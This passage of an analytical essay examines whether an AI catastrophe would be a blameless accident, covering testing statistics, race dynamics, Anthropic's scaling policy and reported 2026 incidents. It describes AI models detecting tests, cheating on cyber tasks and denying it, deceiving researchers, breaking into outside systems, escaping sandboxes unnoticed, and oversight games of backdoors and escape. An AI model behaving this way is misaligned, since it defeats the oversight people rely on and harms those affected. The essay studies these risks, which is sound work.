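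Steven Byrnes pointed to Three Mile Island, which is called an accident even though its official investigation assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted a word for cases where an AI kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on, because newcomers often assume that the danger must come from someone who wants that outcome. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every case. For example, if two countries used AI against each other and everyone died in the crossfire, the systems might have done what their designers intended without anybody misusing them.

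Rob Bensinger was more concerned about the alternatives to "accident". If people spoke of "recklessness risk", a researcher who did not feel reckless at work might conclude that the warning did not apply to them. He thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

Much of this disagreement is about whether "accident" means an event that nobody intended, one that nobody foresaw, or one for which nobody is to blame. Wentworth, Shah and Byrnes are right that ordinary English often requires only that nobody intended the event, and by that standard nearly any catastrophe from misaligned AI would be an accident. Type-0 requires much more, so someone can call misalignment an accident risk, as Byrnes does, and deny without contradiction that it is Type-0.

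Krueger's prediction about how developers will behave does not depend on the word "accident". If he is right to expect negligence and recklessness, most AI catastrophes would fall in the two rows of the table that exclude Type-0. His prediction is about real companies, so what their staff believe is relevant evidence.

### What people inside the companies believe

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI that automates AI research. It describes "a real risk" that capabilities will advance faster than our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), one of the researchers' central concerns is how such self-improvement would interact with misalignment.

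Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called this "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives choose milder words for the press (quoted in Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026).

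Coxon's account of what other people privately think is secondhand, and the joint statement gives no probability. Researchers also don't usually decide what a company releases. An executive may sincerely think the danger is negligible while half the staff put it at 10 percent, but an executive who never looks into the staff's reasons would be negligent. Given this evidence, a leading company would still find it very hard to say that it had no idea misalignment could be catastrophic.

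The company could still say that it did not expect a catastrophe from this particular system, even if its leaders accept a 10 percent chance of disaster over the next ten years. Dividing that risk equally among fifty major releases would put each at about 0.2 percent, twice the one-in-a-thousand limit used above, but almost all of the danger would come from the few most capable systems. The leaders could therefore consistently put today's release well below the limit and expect to stop before a dangerous one.

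Developers who had known for years that dangerous AI systems were possible could still make a Type-0 error by misjudging which release was dangerous. To avoid it, they would have to recognize the dangerous system when they tested it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning in Toronto that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

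## Whether a careful developer would catch the failure before release

Suppose a developer has built an AI system that will eventually seek power against the developer's wishes. A Type-0 disaster requires the usual checks to miss the problem, so that the developer releases the system in good faith. Carlsmith explains how this could happen.

### The decision to release

Carlsmith separates what the developer believes about the system from what the developer stands to gain or lose by releasing it. The gains include profit, power, prestige, new medicines and staying level with a competitor. Even an unsafe system can provide some of these. For example, it can earn a lot of money for two years before turning on people in the third. The losses include lawsuits, new regulation, lost customers and harm to everyone, including the developer's own family. A company therefore doesn't have to be altruistic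 to want a safe product. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

For these reasons Carlsmith doesn't expect developers to intentionally release systems that are obviously misbehaving. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that kills cats, for example. He worries more about systems that behave well enough to look attractive. A careful developer's decision about such a system depends mostly on what the developer believes about it. Ordinary care guarantees only that the developer has looked hard for problems. The accuracy of the developer's beliefs also depends on how good its tools are, how closely use after release resembles the tests, whether the system manipulates the tests, and how much experience people have with earlier alignment problems.

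Some arithmetic shows how good the checks would have to be. Call a system dangerous if releasing it would devastate civilization, and suppose that before testing the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its system is dangerous. Let *t* be the chance that a dangerous system passes all the tests, and assume that a safe one always passes. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a system is dangerous given that it has passed is

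0.1*t* / (0.1*t* + 0.9).

If one in ten dangerous systems passes the tests, a pass lowers the risk from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent. If eight in ten pass, it lowers the risk only to about 8 percent. To get the risk below one in a thousand, the illustrative limit for well-coordinated developers, the tests would have to catch more than 99 percent of dangerous systems. If the starting risk is 1 percent, they would have to catch about 90 percent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the starting estimate, which the tests cannot supply, and on *t*, the share of dangerous systems that pass. Nobody has measured *t*, because there is no collection of truly dangerous systems to test.

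### How a misaligned system could pass

A system could pass its tests without any deceit and still fail after release, because its circumstances change. Carlsmith writes that developers would ideally test a system on the same range of situations it will meet in use. But the world changes, partly because of what the system does, and gaining influence also puts the system in a new situation.

Rare failures are also hard to find. If a failure happens once in 10,000 uses, a thousand test runs will miss it about 90 percent of the time. But if people use the product a million times a day, it will fail about a hundred times daily. As a rule of thumb, *n* test runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million realistic test runs without a failure.

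More realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. In the UK AI Security Institute incident that Christiano recounted, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet and were running it without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The test revealed the problem, but outsiders bore some of the harm. A more capable system might gain lasting influence during such a test without anyone deciding to release it, which Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment".

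Testers sometimes do not know that a test is affecting real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts with internet access that Anthropic had overlooked and came across only while preparing material for an outside review. A much larger search, starting from 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about those transcripts, but the first search missed a case because people did not know where to look.

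Developers also release only systems that seem useful, so a misaligned AI system that was useless would never reach a release decision. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees do not care about people, but they will design vaccines and invent clean energy technology in return for food and entertainment. They cooperate in the laboratory. When a pandemic starts, there is enormous pressure to use them, and as people find more uses for them, the chimpanzees encounter situations in which they could get more food by taking power. The scientists' laboratory observations were all correct, but they did not cover those situations.

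The most troubling possibility is that a system behaves well because it is being tested. Carlsmith cites an example from a simulation of evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from replicating faster over time, so he measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any that were faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria varied the test environment to make it harder to recognize, they evolved to pause at random, so some passed the test and then replicated quickly.

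Unlike these organisms, current AI models can recognize tests, as Christiano warned. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested. Small inconsistencies in the data or in simulated tools' responses can give a test away, so a developer has to make the whole environment convincing.

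Repeated attempts to pass weaken the evidence further. Suppose a dangerous system has a 20 percent chance of passing, and the developer retrains and retests it after each failure. If retraining never removes the danger and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Retraining should make some versions safer, so the real chance that a dangerous version passes would be lower. But a pass on the tenth attempt is much weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the first, and a developer could easily treat the two alike.

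### What testers found in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has been measuring whether people can still tell what AI systems are doing, which its *Technical primer* (2026) calls "monitorability". The primer warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In May 2026, the institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. The institute then tracked those foundations while testing new models before release. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had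 expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

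The institute also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about one in six of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

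The institute told the models to hide or escape, so these experiments measured the models' capabilities and don't show whether they would do either without being told to. A careful developer still has to take the results into account, because they weaken the argument for alignment by default, which relied on models being too weak to hide their plans.

Other tests give some evidence of what models do without such instructions. The institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The cheating is worrying, but the testers caught it, which is somewhat encouraging about the tests.

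Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what a leading developer does with evidence like this. One of the eight main claims in its section on misalignment is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. It treats two of these four as showing only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", so much of its confidence must come from combining them.

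Relying on several arguments works well only if they would fail for different reasons, as with the three arguments about black holes at the LHC. A model that recognized tests and changed its behavior in response could undermine several of the arguments at once. Anthropic lists as limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

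Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

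The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each more capable model. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) described the risk from Anthropic's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company called it low, which may be because this argument had weakened. A developer could move from a safe system to a dangerous one and get the same clean results on the same tests, because the first system was safe due to its limited capability rather than its good behavior.

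In principle, a developer can guard against this by deciding in advance which level of capability should trigger extra caution, but it can be hard to tell when a system has reached that level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research was low in July 2026, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

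The best evidence that checks can work comes from OpenAI, which confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had reportedly ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond the tasks they gave it (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected to launch it in October as a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

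So a leading company looked for misalignment, found it and gave up a commercially valuable release. This also raises the standard of ordinary care, because a competitor that released a model with similar test results could hardly claim afterwards that it had acted as responsible developers normally do. But the decision is weaker evidence that tests would catch a system that hides its misalignment, because this model failed its tests. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it could wait more easily than a company with no new product to sell.

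### Early warnings from weaker systems

If these incidents involve systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, they may give developers the warning they need. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that if AI improves gradually and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it well before it could get out of hand. They would then presumably stop building systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways, and would have time to work on solutions.

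Carlsmith calls such incidents "warning shots" and wants them to come as early as possible, while the systems are easy to control. He doubts they will be enough. Developers may fix the behavior they can see without changing the system's goals, and penalties for lying could even help a model learn which lies its trainers can detect.

He also expects warnings to become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not they become better aligned, because they will be better at predicting what people will notice. Developers might then conclude that earlier models had misbehaved because they were stupid, and that greater intelligence had solved the problem. The period of obvious misbehavior could be very short. A system needs much the same understanding to recognize that power would be useful as to recognize that getting caught would be bad for it, so it may realize the second soon after the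 first.

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence on both sides. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in documents published with earlier models, yet later models still had them. This weakens the assumption that developers will soon solve a problem once they recognize it. The problems may still be fixable, since a company may know of a flaw and tolerate it for the time being.

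However, Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding what they have done, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. So Garfinkel's argument seems right about the present, because people are getting warnings before any catastrophe. But the UK AI Security Institute's results make it less safe to assume that these warnings will continue.

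A Type-0 case would need a developer who responds to these warnings, sees the misbehavior disappear and reasonably concludes that the fix worked. This could happen if the fix taught the system to conceal its misbehavior and the usual tests could not distinguish concealment from improvement. But that conclusion is harder to call reasonable now that Carlsmith and others have published this objection, and a responsible developer should at least try to check for concealment.

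### The "Compton constant"

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, so it matters how well this works when the monitored model is more capable than its monitor. A related measure is Max Tegmark's "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a highly advanced AI. Tegmark estimates it at about 90 percent and wants companies to calculate it before they build such an AI. The name refers to Compton's limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

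The study behind it is *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, in which Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), including Tegmark, had language models play four games. In each game one side, the "Houdini", tried to defeat oversight and the other, the "Guard", tried to prevent this:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating the others.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two arguing models is right.
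- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it.
- In Wargames, an AI at an imaginary company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the AI got out.

Engels and colleagues scored the players with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

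*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points lower than the Houdini wins one game in eleven. Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by which answers people prefer. Comparing this rating with the model's ratings as Guard and Houdini showed how skill in each role changed with general ability.

They then considered nested oversight, a chain of handovers in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger successor. Adding steps makes each one easier but does not always help, because every step has to succeed. Suppose skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger succeeds 50 percent of the time in one step. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 percent of the time, and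 the whole chain succeeds 58 percent of the time. With four steps, the overall rate falls to about 52 percent. Without the Guard's advantage, a single step succeeds 9 percent of the time and a two-step chain only 6 percent.

For a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer in general ability, Engels and colleagues calculated these success rates from their results:

| Game | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
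|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Tegmark's 90 percent is close to the failure rates in the last two games. It is not especially pessimistic within the model, because the calculation uses the best number of steps and the success rates fall further for even stronger systems.

However, the figure is extrapolated from curves fitted to win rates in games between existing models, and is not a measured probability of losing control of advanced AI. It also depends on the choice of a 400-point gap, and a smaller gap would give a lower failure rate. If the Debate game were the best guide to real oversight, the same method would give about 48 percent instead of 90.

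The games are also poor copies of the real problem, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. Pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to humans. Stronger models won that game more often because their altered programs were more likely to work, not because they were better at getting a working flaw past the Guard. In Wargames, stronger models were hardly any better at escaping, which suggests that the overseer's low success rate reflects how much the game favored the escaping side. Real oversight could be easier than these games, or it could be harder, since a real system might find methods that nobody wrote into the rules.

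The figure also applies only if the stronger system is trying to escape, as it is instructed to do in the games. The overall probability of losing control is the product of four probabilities: that someone builds such a system, that it tries to escape, that oversight fails if it does, and that nothing else stops it. The study addresses only the third. If that were 90 percent, the probability of an escape attempt were 50 percent, and the other two were 100 percent, the overall probability would be 45 percent.

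A company that relied only on this kind of oversight would still have reason to worry. Engels and colleagues point out that US regulators want fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. Even the best result in the table falls far short of those standards.

### When several careful developers decide separately

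The discussion so far has considered only one developer, but one company's good judgment offers little protection if another can release a similar system. Carlsmith expects that once some developers can build powerful, goal-directed AI, more and more will be able to, unless someone actively prevents it. These developers will have different beliefs about safety, and some developers will be overconfident.

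It takes only one developer to release the system, so the decision in effect falls to whoever is most optimistic. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Carlsmith mentions a similar effect in auctions, the "winner's curse". If bidders do not know what an oil field is worth, the highest bid tends to come from whoever has overestimated it most. Even if every bidder estimates carefully and without bias, the winner is likely to have paid too much.

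Suppose ten developers can each build the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65 percent. With two developers it would be 19 percent, and with twenty, 88 percent. None of them has to be careless or malicious, and being right nine times out of ten may be good by current standards.

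This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but in practice they would not be, because leading companies use similar training methods and read the same research. If alignment is harder than it looks, it is harder for all of them. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a flaw in the standard tests leads every developer into error at once. Each developer's total chance of error stays at 10 percent if each also has a separate 5.3 percent chance of error when the shared flaw is absent.

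| Type of error | At least one developer releases | All ten think the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Partly shared | 45% | 5% |
| Completely shared | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make a release less likely, because the ten developers no longer have ten separate chances to make a mistake. But they also make it much more likely that nobody recognizes the danger. When errors are independent, a developer about to release the system by mistake usually has eight or nine competitors who have seen the problem. If that developer knew its competitors were holding back the same system for safety reasons, it should treat this as strong evidence against its own judgment. But competing companies rarely know this much about each other's unreleased work.

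In the independent case, if the ten developers voted and released the system only when at least six thought it safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65 percent to about 1 in 7,000. In the partly shared case, the vote would still lead to a mistaken release about 5 percent of the time, because all ten would vote for release whenever the standard tests were flawed.

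## Whether coordinated developers would still go ahead

Ten developers who vote on a release can catch each other's mistakes, but only if they are willing to wait for the result. A developer in a race may release a system it has doubts about. If this leads to a catastrophe, the catastrophe is Type-2a, however thoroughly the developer tested the system. The coordination test therefore depends on what the same developers would have done if they could all have agreed to wait.

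### A model of the decision

Some arithmetic shows how much a rival can change the decision. Give the successful launch of a very powerful AI system a value of 1, a catastrophe a value of −99, and no launch a value of 0. If a well-coordinated group puts the chance of catastrophe at *q*, launching has an expected value of

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−99) = 1 − 100*q*,

so the group goes ahead only if *q* is below 1 percent. The values are arbitrary. Making a catastrophe ten times as bad would lower the limit to about one in a thousand, the figure in the earlier examples.

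Now suppose a lone developer has a rival who will launch a similar system if the developer holds back, and the rival's launch has a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Whoever launches first settles the matter. If the rival succeeds, the developer gains 0.5, because it benefits from the new medicines but not from the profits. Holding back is then worth

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−99) = −19.4.

Launching is better whenever 1 − 100*q* is greater than −19.4, which means whenever *q* is below 20.4 percent.

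The rival makes the limit about twenty times as high. A developer who didn't care who won would still launch at any risk below 20 percent, because its launch would replace a more dangerous one. Wanting to win adds only 0.4 percentage points to the limit.

If the rival's risk is *r*, the limit is 0.005 + 0.995*r, which depends mostly on how dangerous the developer thinks the rival is. Two developers might each put their own risk at 15 percent and the other's at 20, and both would race, although at least one of them must be wrong. The industry's history looks a little like this, as Häggström recounts that OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI later grew out of distrust of OpenAI.

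Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. The model above gives a more hopeful result. If a developer knows its rival will wait, launching is worth 1 − 100*q* and waiting is worth 0, so it prefers to wait too at any risk above 1 percent. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if it is sure the other will. The game becomes more like a prisoner's dilemma if private rewards are large. A developer who valued success at 10 would launch at any risk up to about 9 percent, even if its rival waited.

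### Three cases

The table applies the two limits to three combinations of estimated and true risk.

| What goes wrong | Estimated risk | True risk | Coordinated group (limit 1%) | Lone developer with a rival (limit 20.4%) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake | 0.5% | 60% | Launches | Launches | Type-0 |
| A race | 15% | 15% | Waits | Launches | Type-2a |
| A mistake and a race | 5% | 60% | Waits | Launches | Mixed, so not Type-0 |

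If the developers' only problem is that they misjudge the risk, an agreement between them changes nothing. They expect the launch to be worth 0.5 when it is really worth −59, so they would launch whether or not they coordinated. This is a Type-0 case if they also took ordinary care. A true risk of 60 percent is low for an outcome described as the "default", but raising it to 95 percent would not change the result of the coordination test.

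When a race is the only problem, better information doesn't change the developer's decision, because it already estimates the risk correctly. It expects −14 from launching and −19.4 from letting the rival go first, so it launches, even though both sides would prefer the 0 they would get if both waited. Bostrom describes this choice in his note on a race to superintelligence.

In the mixed case, either coordination or an accurate risk estimate would have stopped the launch. A coordinated group would wait at an estimated risk of 5 percent. A developer who knew that the true risk was 60 percent would also wait, even with a rival about to launch at 20 percent. Because coordination alone would have stopped the launch, the case fails the coordination test in Bostrom's definition of Type-0, even though the developer underestimated the risk by a factor of twelve.

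However, correcting one developer's mistake might not prevent the disaster, because the rival would still launch at 20 percent. If the rival's system had the same hidden flaw, *r* would also be 60 percent and the developer's limit would rise to 60.2 percent, so a developer who knew the truth would launch anyway. To prevent the disaster, both sides would have to learn the truth and be able to count on each other to stop.

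### What developers say about their rivals

Employees and executives of AI companies often say they cannot slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that employees of leading companies signed in July 2026, describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Fortune reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

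OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI development, and that OpenAI had helped with the statement's wording. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The situation Zhao described closely resembles Bostrom's Type-2a version of the atomic bomb test.

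Companies have a motive to talk this way, since blaming rivals makes their own choices look forced. Asking for an agreement also carries little risk when nobody is offering one. The signers ask the US government to help develop the means to slow down, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. A signer could think that today's systems are safe enough to release whether or not they have competitors, and worry only about later ones. Anthropic's behavior in June 2026 fits this reading. It called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*) and released its most capable public model five days later.

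Companies can also stop on their own despite competitive pressure, at least briefly. According to Axios, OpenAI paused model training in July after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. We can't infer from either decision what OpenAI would do if stopping meant losing its position for good.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment

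A change in Anthropic's safety policy is better evidence than general remarks, because Anthropic wrote down how its decisions depend on its competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as the first framework of its kind and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

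Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

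When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version of its policy, it gave three reasons why the old one had become hard to apply. Two of them were that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. For example, the research organization RAND describes a security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

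The remaining reason was that Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. This problem has little to do with rivals, since a perfectly coordinated industry would also have to decide how to respond to ambiguous results and could make a Type-0 mistake in doing so.

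Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has included an appendix on competitors since version 3.0. In that version, Anthropic commits to delay if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The appendix contains no commitment to delay when a competitor is close behind and careless. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still had an appendix on competitors.

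This is roughly how the developer in the model behaves. It accepts at most 1 percent risk when it has no rival, about 1.5 percent when its rival's risk is 1 percent, and 20.4 percent when its rival's risk is 20 percent. The old policy set a limit that did not depend on *r*. Under the new policy, Anthropic may accept more risk when its competitors are more dangerous, which in the worst case is Type-2a behavior by design. Anthropic defends this by arguing that the alternative would be worse for everyone, and in the model this is true for any developer that really is safer than its rival.

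Version 3.0 also has a rule that could reveal such a case. If Anthropic judges the risk from the industry's AI systems to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems pose risks anyway, its Risk Report must explain the comparison. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and a second governance body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the report. By using this argument, Anthropic would come close to admitting that its estimate was above the limit for a coordinated group. In August 2026, the company called the misalignment risk from its models low, so it has not said that it is in this position.

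Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the change as abandoning a promise not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start. Even if Karnofsky is right, the reversal may make coordination harder. In an assurance game, each side waits only if it trusts the other to wait, and competitors have less reason to trust a promise to pause after seeing a company withdraw one.

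In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* criticized Anthropic more harshly, for racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI might escape human control and put too much power in a few hands. It accused the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and called its conduct a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The Center publishes their newsletter, so this is the organizers' own account. The statement appeared the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised more than $81 billion. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the signers ranged from Nobel and Turing Award winners to Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under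 the name Beff Jezos.

"Quietly" seems unfair, since Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length, but the pledge did become weaker. If the critics are right that Anthropic is reckless, a resulting catastrophe would not be Type-0, because a reckless developer knows the risk. Their charge doesn't fit neatly under Type-2a either, because they accuse Anthropic of wanting power, and a company that wants power might go ahead even if every rival agreed to stop.

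### Reasons to go ahead without a rival

Coordinated developers might accept a substantial risk because they think the benefits are worth it. In the model above, a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a success is good, and some serious analyses put the ratio much lower.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarizes several models of this choice by the economist Charles Jones. Jones's 2016 model treats safety as a luxury good. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them but an extra year of life still matters a lot, so it can be best to restrain growth or redirect innovation toward safety. In a 2024 model, a planner concerned with total welfare decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If the AI also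 lowers death rates, the planner accepts much more risk.

A simple example, not Jones's, shows why the first of these matters so much. Suppose a year of ordinary life is worth 6 units and AI would make everyone a thousand times richer permanently. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, each year is then worth 6 + ln 1000, or about 12.9, and the planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 1 − 6/12.9, or about 54 percent. If people instead tire of consumption faster, so that becoming *c* times richer adds only 1 − 1/*c* units, a year can never be worth more than 7, and the planner would accept a risk of at most about 14 percent, however rich people become.

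Bostrom's own analysis gives even higher limits. He rejects the comparison between superintelligence and Russian roulette, and prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive now will die eventually without radically better medicine. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

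(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Coordinated developers could also wait for better safety methods, so Bostrom asks how long they should wait. A simplified version of his reasoning gives a rough answer. Suppose a launch has a 20 percent risk today, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18 percent, which raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent. But if people have 40 years left on average and a constant chance of dying, one in 40 of them, or 2.5 percent, will die during that year, which cancels the gain. Developers who started at 40 percent would therefore wait between six and seven years, until the risk fell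 to about 20 percent, and then launch. Bostrom likewise finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

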